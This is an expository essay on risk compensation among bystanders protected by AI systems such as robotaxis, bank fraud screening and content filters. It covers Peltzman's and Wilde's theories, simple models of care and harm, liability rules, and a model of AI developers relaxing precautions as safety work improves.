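# Bystanders who take fewer precautions because they believe AI protects them

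## Who counts as a bystander and what risk compensation is

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take less care when they feel better protected. Most research on it concerns road traffic, where the usual question is whether drivers with better brakes or seat belts drive faster or pay less attention. Risk compensation is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that such behaviour had cancelled the benefits of American car safety rules.

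AI systems that brake cars, screen payments and filter what children see online now protect many people who play no part in running them. People who know about this protection may become less careful. That removes part of the benefit, and a large enough drop in care can increase total harm.

An operator is the person or organisation that runs, supervises or configures a safety system. A bystander is someone whose safety the system affects but who does none of those things. A precaution is anything a person does, at some inconvenience or expense, to make harm to themselves or others less likely.

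### Three cases

A pedestrian wants to cross a street as a robotaxi approaches. The robotaxi is an automated vehicle (AV), one that drives itself without human supervision, at least under set conditions. The vehicle's braking software protects its passengers and also the pedestrian, who has no dealings with the operator, the company that runs the fleet. The precaution the pedestrian might skip is waiting at the kerb. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, ranks letting the vehicle pass as the least risky choice at an unmarked crossing point, followed by crossing behind it and then crossing in front of it. Many pedestrians already skip the wait. Hulse cites research in which 60 to 65 percent did not let human-driven vehicles go first, though the gaps they accepted were rarely shorter than two seconds and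 more often at least three. The worry, which Hulse traces to a 2018 paper by Millard-Ball, is that pedestrians will take more risks around AVs because they expect them to be more cautious and law-abiding than human drivers.

A bank customer is about to send money to a new payee. The bank runs software that scores payments for signs of fraud and holds suspicious ones. This makes the bank the operator, and the screening protects the customer's money as well as the bank's. The precautions the customer might skip are dull tasks such as reading the monthly statement, comparing account numbers, and phoning a supplier whose invoice suddenly shows new bank details.

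A parent who turns on a content filter on a child's tablet might then supervise the child less. A software company maintains the filter, but the parent is partly an operator because they turn it on and choose its settings, so they don't fit the definitions neatly. A parent whose child brings home a laptop that the school filters is much closer to a bystander, although they might relax their supervision in the same way. In both cases the child bears the harm when the parent relaxes, whereas the pedestrian and the bank customer mostly put themselves at risk.

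### Carelessness of other kinds

Operators can stop supervising, as when a safety driver in a test vehicle looks at a phone instead of the road, or a fraud analyst clears alerts without reading them. A crash caused by an inattentive safety driver may look just like one caused by a careless pedestrian, but the remedies differ. An employer can train the safety driver, monitor the driver's gaze or hire someone else, while nobody has that control over the pedestrian.

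Drivers whose cars protect them better may also drive more dangerously, which puts people outside the car at greater risk. Peltzman was concerned about this and reported that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, according to Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. That shift could happen without any change in pedestrians' behaviour. If anything, pedestrians should have become more careful as traffic became more dangerous, and *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* treats Peltzman's omission of this response as an inconsistency in his argument. "Inconsistency" seems too strong, because pedestrians can take more care and still die in greater numbers. But a rise in pedestrian deaths alone is not enough to tell whether drivers or pedestrians became less careful.

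Pedestrians probably took fewer precautions at painted crosswalks. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) describes a count by Herms of collisions at 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks over five years. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians in the marked crosswalks and 31 in the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the collision rate per user was still about twice as high there. Evans concludes that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified. This is an inference, because Herms did not ask pedestrians how safe they felt. Still, Peltzman's mechanism cannot easily explain the result, because the paint does not protect drivers.

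Insurance and refunds make people careless in another way, which economists call moral hazard. An insured person has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for, and the insurer cannot observe how careful that person is. Vrolix separates this effect on prevention from the effect of insurance on how readily people file claims, and only the effect on prevention matters for safety. When a bank promises to refund stolen money, moral hazard arises because a customer who counts on the refund skips the phone call to the supplier, knowing the bank will bear the loss. A customer who trusts the screening software skips the same call because they expect no loss. Withdrawing the refund promise therefore gives the first customer a reason to start phoning again but has little effect on the second.

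Many writers do not distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard. Vrolix uses the terms interchangeably for most of her review, and *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, an article on detecting illness from people's web searches, gives moral hazard as another name for risk compensation. The distinction is worth keeping for AI protection because a false belief about how well a system works needs a different remedy from a true belief about who will pay.

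### Partial offset and Peltzman's reasoning

In a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in New Delhi in 2000, Hedlund described risk compensation as what happens when people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. The broader term "behavioural adaptation" covers every change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, including changes for the better.

Peltzman derived his version from ordinary price theory. Driving fast or inattentively saves time and effort and can be fun, but it adds to the risk of death. A safer car reduces that added risk, so drivers will respond by driving faster or less attentively, just as people usually buy more of a good when its price falls. They need not end up in more danger than before. The theory does not predict how much of the safety benefit they will give up, though Peltzman's data suggested nearly all of it.

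The amount is what matters for policy, and the offset ratio expresses it: the share of a protection's expected benefit that is lost because people take less care. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 10 percent if nobody changes their behaviour, and deaths fall by 6 percent. The offset ratio, if changed behaviour explains the shortfall, is 0.4. At 1 the benefit has gone entirely, and above 1 total harm has risen. Evans uses an equivalent formula:

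actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

Here f is the feedback from human behaviour, and the offset ratio is −f. Evans prefers the neutral word "feedback" because a safety measure can also make people more careful by reminding them of danger. In that case, f is positive and the offset ratio is negative.

A 1976 experiment by Evans and Herman measured how much of an added safety margin drivers give up. Drivers sat in a stationary car at a crossing of two private roads and indicated the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the stationary car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave the drivers 0.50 seconds more physical safety margin than restricted acceleration, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, giving up about 74 percent of the added margin. These drivers had practised with the car in each condition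 and knew what it could do, which is rarely true of a pedestrian judging a robotaxi.

### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), concluding that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk the population is willing to accept. Biologists use "homeostasis" for the way a body holds its temperature steady, and in Wilde's theory people regulate risk in a similar way. They continually compare the risk they perceive with the level they are willing to accept. When a new road or a better car pushes perceived risk below that level, they drive faster or otherwise expose themselves to more risk until the two match again. The resulting accidents later affect how risky people think the road is.

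If this is right, the offset ratio is always about 1 in the long run, and engineering alone has no lasting benefit. Only measures that change the target level of risk can help. Vrolix lists the four that Wilde favoured: rewards for safe behaviour, rewards for having no crashes, penalties for unsafe behaviour, and penalties for crashes.

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier levels within about a year. Drivers evidently took more care while the roads felt strange. But they could also have relaxed because they got used to the new side, without a fixed target level of risk governing all their driving. The switch also scared drivers temporarily rather than protecting them permanently, so it is weak evidence about what happens after a lasting safety improvement.

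Researchers dispute whether the theory can be tested and whether the evidence supports it. Vrolix notes that Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their targets or how to measure them. For the same reason, Adams calls the theory "plausible but untestable" in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, though he also thinks people often underestimate risk compensation. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, describe three ways people might restore their old level of risk. They can behave differently within the activity, switch to another mode of travel, or avoid the physical risk. The paper reports little empirical support for this three-way model. Having so many routes also makes a negative result hard to interpret, because a defender of the theory can always say that people restored the risk in a way the study did not measure. Wilde, Robertson and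 Pless debate a version of this problem in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, where they argue over whether making one stretch of road safer moves accidents to another.

The other objection is that the theory can be tested and has failed. Evans points out that American traffic deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and that rural main roads had more than nine times the death rate of urban interstates. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour rather than per mile, but Evans argues that no reasonable conversion could bring differences that large close to zero. He also finds that offsets in the studies he reviews vary widely and are mostly incomplete. For example, Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but still had a larger margin before skidding.

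Evans's argument is stronger, at least against the claim that offset is complete and universal. Wilde's psychological claim, that people respond to the risk they perceive, can still hold without complete offset. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) explicitly separate the two claims in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*. They found that people stood closer to someone in a mask when they believed the mask lowered the risk of infection, but the shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection. Partial offset is enough to justify concern about bystanders. If a city or a bank had justified a system by its full expected benefit, an offset ratio of 0.5 would be a serious loss.

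### When people compensate

Hedlund proposed four conditions that help predict whether people will compensate for a measure, and Vrolix gives a rule of thumb for each. Under these rules, people will not compensate if they do not notice the measure, if it does not affect them, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if someone else tightly controls what they do. If none of these applies, people could compensate, but the rules do not predict by how much.

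Visibility separates the robotaxi from the bank. A robotaxi with company markings and sensors on its roof is easy to recognise from the kerb. Fraud screening runs out of sight, and most customers learn of it from an advertisement or from a payment that the bank holds up. On the road this difference matters a great deal: Evans knows of no case in which a safety change that road users could not see produced a measurable response. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the contrast between better brakes, which tempt people to drive faster, and shatterproof windscreens, which do not. (A laboratory study complicates the rule a little. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, found more risk-taking among people who wore a helmet merely as a mount for an eye tracker.)

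A bank can therefore create the problem by advertising. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* similarly predicts, but does not test, that if a search engine company announces that it screens searches for signs of disease, users may wait for an alert instead of seeing a doctor. Only around 16 percent of users in the data it cites had searched for their symptoms before diagnosis, so for most people the software would have had few relevant searches to analyze.

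Hedlund's condition of effect includes whether people feel safer, so it depends largely on perceived protection, meaning how well a person believes the system protects them, regardless of how well it actually does. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which safety worsens whenever the feeling of safety grows faster than safety itself. A pedestrian who steps out and watches the robotaxi stop gets feedback within seconds, but cannot learn the failure rate this way. The failure rate is the probability that the protection does not prevent harm once a dangerous situation has arisen. Fifty smooth stops look the same whether the car fails once in a thousand times or once in a million. The bank customer gets almost no feedback when screening works, and with a filter it is usually the child who sees the blocked page.

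Road research also suggests that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents, such as antilock brakes, than for devices that reduce the harm accidents cause, such as airbags. Robotaxi braking and fraud screening are preventive, while a refund reduces the harm afterward.

People can also become less careful in situations the system does not protect, which is called spillover. A pedestrian who is used to robotaxis might step out in front of an ordinary car. Evans mentions a possible parallel from Alabama, where minor crashes increased on stretches of interstate that kept a 55 mph limit after the limit on other stretches rose to 65.

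The pedestrian saves a few seconds by not waiting. Evans doubts that people weigh such small savings against their lives, and observes that the same people will wait for a lift that is slower than the stairs. The bank customer saves some minutes and an awkward phone call. The parent has by far the most to gain, since supervising a child can take a whole afternoon.

People's control over their own precautions varies more within each case than between cases. A pedestrian at an unmarked crossing point decides alone when to go, but a barrier would remove that choice. A bank can make customers confirm a payee's name or wait a day before a large transfer, however much they trust the screening, but it cannot make them read their statements. A parent at home can choose how much to supervise. A parent who works until six is not supervising before then, so during those hours the filter adds protection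 without displacing any supervision.

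## When relaxed precautions raise total harm in theory

Better fraud screening stops a larger share of bad payments, but total losses can rise if customers check their payments much less. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* credits Lave and Weber with first suggesting in 1970, five years before Peltzman, that people offset safety gains. A small model can show what the outcome depends on.

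### A model of care and harm

Harm is the failure rate multiplied by the frequency of dangerous situations:

harm = q × e(x)

Here q is the failure rate, x is the amount of care the bystander takes, and e(x) is how often dangerous situations arise at that level of care. For the bank customer, a dangerous situation is an attempt to pay a fraudster, and q is the share of those attempts that the software lets through. More care means fewer dangerous situations, so e(x) falls as x rises.

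Suppose the bank upgrades its software, q falls, and customers respond by checking less. Harm falls only if

e(new care) / e(old care) < old q / new q

If the new software misses bad payments at a quarter of the old software's rate, the number of bad payments can quadruple before the benefit is gone. At that point the offset ratio is 1.

Customers decide how far to relax by weighing the bother of checking against the losses they expect. In the model, a customer picks the x that minimises

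x + b × L × e(x)

where x is minutes of checking per month, L is the loss from one successful fraud (converted into minutes of the customer's time), and b is the failure rate the customer believes the software has. The true failure rate q does not appear in this formula, because customers can act only on what they believe. Few people do such a sum, of course. The model needs only that they drop precautions that no longer seem worth the trouble.

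### How fast danger grows as care falls

If e(x) = 1/x, halving the checking time doubles the number of dangerous payments, and the customer's best choice is x = √(bL). Suppose L is 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, and the old software misses 20 percent of dangerous payments. A customer who knows the miss rate checks for 20 minutes a month, tries to pay a fraudster once every 20 months, and loses money once every 100 months.

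The upgrade cuts the failure rate to 5 percent. If the customer kept checking for 20 minutes, a fraud would succeed once every 400 months. But a customer who knows about the upgrade cuts back to 10 minutes, which doubles the dangerous payments, and a fraud succeeds once every 200 months. Harm falls by half instead of three quarters, so the offset ratio is one third.

Now suppose e(x) = exp(−x), with x in larger units and L equal to 100 of them. At a failure rate of 20 percent, the customer chooses x ≈ 3.0, which gives the same starting point as before, with one dangerous payment every 20 months and one loss every 100. After the upgrade, the customer chooses x ≈ 1.6, and dangerous payments become four times as frequent. Losses still come once every 100 months, so the relaxed precautions completely offset the upgrade, even though nobody in this example is mistaken about anything.

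The difference lies in what the last bit of care achieves. With e = 1/x, going from 20 to 21 minutes removes about 5 percent of the danger, while going from 5 to 6 minutes removes about 17 percent. Care becomes more effective in proportion as the customer does less of it, and this gives the customer a reason to stop relaxing. With the exponential curve, each unit of care removes the same percentage of danger whatever the starting point. The customer therefore keeps relaxing until the expected loss is back where it was. In general, when beliefs are correct,

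harm = 1 / (L × r)

where r is the proportional rate at which extra care reduces danger at the chosen level of care. If r rises as people relax, the offset is partial. If r stays constant it is complete, and if r falls, harm goes up. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, likewise found that one parameter, the coefficient of diminishing returns, measures the size of the offset. He also derived the exact conditions under which the offset is more than complete, and showed that people who dislike risk more strongly offset relatively more.

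Offsetting stops once people are taking no precautions. In the exponential example, the customer stops checking when the failure rate falls to 1 percent, so any further improvement reduces harm with no offset.

The model assumes that better protection always makes care less worthwhile, but some technology has the opposite effect. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, contrast better brakes with rumble strips, ridges that make a noise when a car drifts off the road. Better brakes plausibly make a driver's attention more useful, so the driver may become more attentive. Rumble strips are a substitute for staying alert. Most fraud screening is also a substitute for alertness, but when a bank shows customers the account holder's registered name before a payment, each minute of checking becomes more productive, and customers might then check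 more.

### Better off with as many accidents

In the exponential example, fraud is as common after the upgrade as before, but the customer is better off. Time spent on checking plus expected losses falls from about 4.0 units to 2.6. The customer could have stayed as careful as before and suffered fewer frauds, but chose the free time because it was worth more to them.

Hoy and Polborn give an example in which people fall ill more often but are still better off. A better treatment reduces the harm from a disease from 10 healthy years of life to 9. People then take fewer precautions, and their chance of catching the disease rises from 20 to 30 percent. The expected loss from illness rises from 2.0 to 2.7 years, but the burden of precautions, measured in the same units, falls from 5.0 to 4.05, so the total falls from 7.0 to 6.75. When people choose how careful to be, they respond to a less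 severe loss just as they do to a less likely one, because only the product of severity and probability matters.

An economist who counts all of this treatment's effects would call it a success, even though a regulator who counts only illnesses would call it a failure. For AI protection, the economist's verdict depends on two assumptions that are often false: that people know how well the system works, and that the person who takes fewer precautions is the one who gets hurt.

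### Believing too much in the protection

In this version of the bank example, e is still 1/x, but the customer misjudges the upgraded software. The upgrade cuts the failure rate from 20 percent in the first row to 5 percent in all the others.

| Software | Believed failure rate | Minutes of checking per month | Dangerous payments per month | Successful frauds per month | Checking time plus expected loss (minutes) |
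| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 0.20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 40 |
| New | 0.20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 25 |
| New | 0.05 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 20 |
| New | 0.0125 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 25 |
| New | 0.002 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 52 |

A customer who believes the failure rate is 1.25 percent suffers as many frauds as under the old software. If the customer believes the rate is lower than that, the upgrade increases fraud. The customer's total time lost exceeds the old level of 40 minutes only if the believed rate is below about 0.36 percent. Between 0.36 and 1.25 percent, the customer suffers more fraud but is still better off overall than before. A bank that cared only about reducing the number of frauds would do best to install the upgrade without telling customers.

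If beliefs were correct before the upgrade and e = 1/x, harm rises when people overrate the new protection by a larger factor than the real improvement. Here the real improvement is fourfold (0.20 to 0.05), so the threshold is a belief of 0.0125, which overrates the protection by a factor of four. A larger real improvement leaves more room for error.

The rule is specific to this curve. With e = 1/x³, where danger grows faster as care falls, overrating the software by a factor of about 1.6 is enough to raise harm. With the exponential curve, any overrating is enough. The result also depends on what customers believed before the upgrade. If they had overrated the software fourfold both before and after it, fraud would still halve, because the damage comes from exaggerating the improvement.

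Experience corrects such mistakes slowly. A customer who checks for 10 minutes a month encounters a dangerous payment every 10 months, and would need more than 80 years to encounter a hundred. About five of those would succeed at the true failure rate, compared with one at the believed rate of 1.25 percent. Individuals will rarely collect enough evidence to tell these rates apart, so they depend on what the bank or the press tells them.

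### Harm to other people and failures that strike together

Total harm can also rise when a customer's relaxed precautions endanger someone else. Suppose each dangerous payment exposes a supplier, whose real invoice goes unpaid, to an expected loss of R minutes that the screening does not reduce. Before the upgrade, the customer's expected loss per dangerous payment is 400 minutes, so the combined monthly harm to both parties is (400 + R) × 0.05 minutes. After the upgrade, the combined harm is (100 + R) × 0.10 minutes. This is higher than before if R is above 200, even though the customer's beliefs are correct and the customer's own losses have halved.

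Hoy and Polborn show that this can leave everyone worse off. In another version of their disease example, a person's own precautions provide 30 percent of the protection and other people's precautions provide 70 percent. The same improvement in treatment leads everyone to take slightly fewer precautions, and the chance of illness rises from 10 to 13 percent. Each person saves a little effort but is harmed by everyone else's relaxation, so the average total cost rises from 1.45 to 1.535. They get a similar result for a treatment that works completely for some people and not at all for others, when nobody knows which group they are in. That case has the same mathematical form as a failure rate. If people's risks depended only on their own care, neither improvement could make them worse off.

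*The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) makes a sharper distinction. In its model, rules that reduce the loss per accident increase the harm people do to others, while rules that reduce the number of accidents decrease it. By this distinction, fraud screening and automatic braking would reduce harm to others. But Hoy and Polborn's rumble strips are a counterexample, because they prevent accidents and can still make drivers less alert and the road more dangerous for others. Hoy and Polborn's condition, whether the technology makes care more or less productive, seems the better guide. It also fits the content filter, which makes a parent's supervision seem less valuable, at the child's expense.

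The figures so far are averages, which don't show whether failures are correlated. An average failure rate of 5 percent can mean that the software misses a few payments every day or that it occasionally stops working for everybody. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers like the one in the table. Together they start 500 dangerous payments a month at 20 minutes of checking and 1,000 at 10 minutes. If the software is down for a month, all of these payments go through. The upgrade has therefore halved the average number of frauds but doubled the number in the worst month.

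If each fraud does the same damage no matter how many others happen at the same time, only the average matters and the bank's customers have still gained. They may lose overall if simultaneous frauds do more damage than the same number spread out, for instance because the bank cannot trace a thousand payments at once. Harm from computer crime can also compound somewhat for a single victim. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Optimal Cyber-Insurance Contract Design for Dynamic Risk Management and Mitigation*, treat cyber risks as strongly correlated because an attacker who captures one device can go on to steal data or install ransomware. The carelessness in their model is moral hazard, since insured users may click on more phishing emails because somebody else will pay. Users who trusted an email filter too much would be exposed to the same chain of attacks.

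### Crossing in front of cars that always yield

The analysis so far has assumed that the bystander's behaviour does not affect the failure rate. On a street, however, the car responds to the pedestrian, and the pedestrian knows it. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) analyses this as the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

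Most pedestrians give way to human drivers, even where the law gives pedestrians priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. An AV is never drunk, and its makers program it to obey the law and avoid collisions, so it will stop for any pedestrian who steps out if it has room to brake. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could cross "with impunity", and that cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. In TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*, he adds that parents may feel more confident about letting children play on residential streets.

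In the model, a pedestrian steps out if the time saved is worth more than b × L. Suppose crossing now saves 10 seconds, and the pedestrian regards a collision as no worse than losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. They will then cross if they believe the chance of a collision is below one in a million. Unlike the bank customer, who trims a few minutes, the pedestrian switches from waiting to going at a single level of believed risk, so a small change in belief could change the behaviour of many people at once.

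If AVs stop almost every time, q is so small that e can grow enormously before harm rises. Millard-Ball mainly predicts delay. AVs in dense city centres would crawl, and some trips would shift to walking and cycling. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Planners could respond by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and fining jaywalkers, or by giving the streets to pedestrians and moving drop-off points to the edge of the district.

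The danger arises when the car cannot brake in time. A car travelling at 30 mph that can slow by 7 metres per second every second needs about 13 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while detecting the pedestrian. Within that distance, no software can prevent a collision unless the car can steer around the pedestrian. A pedestrian who has learned that "AVs always stop" may step into a gap too short for the car to stop. Shorter gaps are also where behaviour has the most room to change. As Hulse notes, most pedestrians already go ahead of human-driven vehicles, so the share who go first could not even double.

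The game also requires pedestrians to know which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that driverless cars will arrive gradually, and that people who cannot tell them from other cars may keep waiting. If they stop waiting anyway, they will also take less care around cars with human drivers, whose failure rate has not improved.

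An AV need not always yield, and Waymo has made its robotaxis more assertive. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a vehicle that follows a game-theoretic strategy called Sequential Chicken. As the pedestrian and the vehicle approach the same spot, each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. The best strategy for both is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, but always to keep a small chance of not yielding, which stops pedestrians from walking out every time.

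Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle with a safety operator on board. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps to match its speed. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57 percent of the time. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well, but only on the assumption that they considered a collision as bad as losing 3 seconds. A collision at such speeds would hardly hurt, and Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle come too close.

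The operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said that they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This is a small example of risk compensation by bystanders, although the protection they relied on was a human with a cut-off switch. The experiment had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always yields, so it cannot show that an assertive vehicle makes pedestrians more careful. In the harm model, making a vehicle assertive raises q in order to lower e, which reduces injuries only if e falls by a larger factor than q rises. Assertiveness could also lower e through delay or discomfort alone, without any increase in collisions.

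### Human drivers, car makers and liability

Drivers of ordinary cars are also bystanders to autonomous vehicles (AVs). In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2020) model how these drivers behave as AVs become more common. A lawmaker first decides how to divide the cost of crashes. A single manufacturer then decides how good its AVs' sensors will be, weighing their cost against its share of crash losses. Finally, human drivers, who can tell AVs from human-driven cars, choose how much care to take around each.

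In the basic version, drivers take less care around AVs than around each other. As the AV share of traffic grows to about 70 percent, the manufacturer fits better sensors and drivers relax further. Di and colleagues call this moral hazard, which they define as any reduction in care when the road becomes safer, so their term includes risk compensation. They cite an earlier model by Chatterjee and Davis in which drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as AVs spread.

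Crashes fall all the same. In this model the AV's care and the driver's care add up, and the chance of a crash depends on the sum:

chance of a crash = 1 / (10 × AV care + 10 × driver care + 1)

Crashes would become more likely only if drivers gave up more care than the autonomous vehicles (AVs) add, and with these numbers they don't. Crashes between AVs and human drivers do become more common until AVs make up about half of traffic, but mainly because that is when the two meet most often.

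The total crash rate does rise in one variant. If the manufacturer puts much more weight on saving money on sensors, AVs become less careful than humans, and crashes increase as the AV share grows from zero to about 40 percent. Human drivers respond by taking more care, so the added harm comes from the operator's side despite greater caution by bystanders. Dedicated AV lanes don't necessarily help either. The manufacturer no longer has to worry about human drivers, so it fits poorer sensors, and the total crash rate is higher than in mixed traffic when the AV share is below about 60 percent.

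The lawmaker uses comparative negligence, a rule that splits the cost of a crash according to how far each party fell short of proper care. Under contributory negligence, as the paper describes it, a driver who alone was negligent pays the whole cost. Di and colleagues express the comparative rule through k, the standard of care expected of human drivers divided by the standard expected of AVs. If a driver takes half as much care as the AV, the driver pays two thirds of the loss when the standards are equal (k = 1), about 91 percent when k = 5, and about 29 percent when k = 0.2.

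At k = 0.2, drivers always take little care, since the manufacturer pays for most of the damage and fits excellent sensors to avoid it. At k = 5 they take more care, but their care still declines as AVs spread. The k that minimises the total cost to society starts above 1 and falls below 1 once AVs make up half of traffic. While AVs are in the minority, this optimal rule leads to slightly more crashes than equal standards do, because the lawmaker counts the cost of care as well as the cost of crashes.

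These results illustrate how the incentives interact and are not forecasts. Di and colleagues chose the parameters partly to guarantee that the game has a single solution. They also assume that the number of AVs doesn't change how careful drivers are with each other, which rules out spillover, and that drivers respond to the AVs' real level of care. If drivers overrated that care, the outcome would be worse, for the same reasons as in the bank example.

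Liability is a weak remedy when people overrate the protection AI gives them. A driver or pedestrian weighs their share of the loss multiplied by the chance they think it will happen, so increasing that share has little effect if the loss seems almost impossible. With e = 1/x, if people believe the failure rate is a quarter of its true value, the law would have to quadruple their share of the loss to restore the lost care. Pedestrians already bear most of the loss from a collision through their own injuries, so the law has little room to increase their share.

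Full compensation from the operator would create moral hazard among road users. Di and colleagues mention a proposal by Shavell that would, in effect, tax accidents on roads where every car is an AV. The manufacturer would pay for the harm, but the money would go to the state, so the tax would not by itself insure the victims.

### Fraudsters who adapt

Unlike traffic accidents, fraud is deliberate, and fraudsters choose how often to attack, whom to attack and how. They respond to the chance that an attempt succeeds, which depends on both the software and the customer's vigilance, so the number of attacks can rise or fall after an upgrade. In the bank example, if customers' beliefs are correct, the upgrade halves the chance of success. Fraud becomes less profitable, and some fraudsters should give up. If customers instead believe the failure rate is 0.2 percent, the chance of success is two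 and a half times what it was before the upgrade, and fraud should attract more people. In both cases, the fraudsters' response magnifies the upgrade's effect.

Fraudsters can also target the people who have relaxed their precautions most. A bank that uses average vigilance to predict its losses may then underestimate them, because the attacks will fall on customers who are less vigilant than average.

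The more serious problem is that fraudsters learn to get past the software, because they can see which payments go through and copy them. Suppose customers correctly learned that the failure rate had dropped from 20 percent to 5 percent, and halved their checking to 10 minutes. If the failure rate then drifts up to 10 percent and customers do not notice, fraud is as common as before the upgrade. If it returns to 20 percent, fraud is twice as common as before, because customers check half as much. This can happen even if nobody exaggerated the software's quality, since customers' belief was accurate when they formed it but went out of date. AVs face less of this problem, since pedestrians who exploit their caution are not usually trying to cause a collision.

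### Developers who were holding back

Operators can also undo safety gains. In a 2024 model by the economist Philip Trammell, the party that relaxes its precautions is an AI developer, and the harm is a catastrophe that affects everyone. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which combines how capable its system is and how widely it is deployed. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), so a higher C increases the risk, and more safety work reduces the risk at any given C.

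If all goes well the developer receives a benefit of C + k, and in a catastrophe it gets zero. The number k measures how much better the developer considers life without the AI system than a catastrophe. The developer maximises

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

and the best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is less than k. Every extra unit of safety work therefore leads to an extra unit of capability.

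If k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37 percent regardless of safety work. In the more plausible case where k is positive, safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1 and S = 1, the developer does not deploy and survival is certain, but the chance falls to 61 percent at S = 2 and 47 percent at S = 4. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. Like Peltzman, Trammell reasons from prices, treating risk as the price of capability, which safety work lowers.

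The extreme result depends on the benefit from more capability having no limit. Suppose C cannot usefully go above 3. Safety work is then harmful up to S = 4, but beyond that the developer gains nothing by raising C further, and the chance of survival rises to 69 percent at S = 8 and 90 percent at S = 30. In Trammell's account, aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes had remained as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would have flown and few would have died in crashes. Once people were flying in large numbers, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had very little to gain from flying more recklessly.

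Trammell expects compensation to be stronger when developers race each other. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a related problem with two firms that share the risk of an industry-wide accident. A safety warning from one firm reduces this risk, but it may also prompt the other to press ahead, which increases it. Paying firms to report hazards can therefore raise the overall risk. For example, if a warning removes 1 percentage point of risk and the rival's reaction adds 4, the warning does net harm when the chance of that reaction is above 25 percent.

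A critic objected that Trammell's reversal happens only if developers are holding back a good deal because of safety concerns. If they are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to abandon, and safety work simply reduces the risk. Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint in 2024, but thought this could change once systems offered very large benefits along with very large dangers. The objection weakens as developers begin to delay or withhold systems on safety grounds, since better safety work could reverse those decisions. The critic also pointed out that developers learn how dangerous a system is from much of what people call safety work. This can make them more cautious, particularly the most optimistic developer, who would otherwise go ahead first.

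## Accident records on seat belts and tests of helmet wearers

Most measurements of the offset come from people who take less care because of protection they use themselves, such as drivers in seat belts, racing drivers in neck restraints and cyclists in helmets. These people are not bystanders, but researchers have studied them for half a century, and the data are the best available guide to how large the offset ratio tends to be.

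### Peltzman's estimate

According to Econlib, the American government required carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. The engineers assumed people would drive the safer cars as they had driven the old ones.

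Peltzman dropped that assumption. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he fitted an equation to yearly American road death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the rules took effect. It related deaths to income, the cost of having an accident, alcohol consumption, driving speeds, the share of young drivers and a time trend. He then put in the figures for 1966 to 1972 to predict how many people would have died without regulation, and compared the prediction with the actual number.

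The totals were about the same as the equation predicted. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. In the abstract, reproduced in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman calls the offsets "virtually complete", meaning an offset ratio of about 1. His most confident result, reprinted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Later that year, in the monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he made the much weaker claim that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

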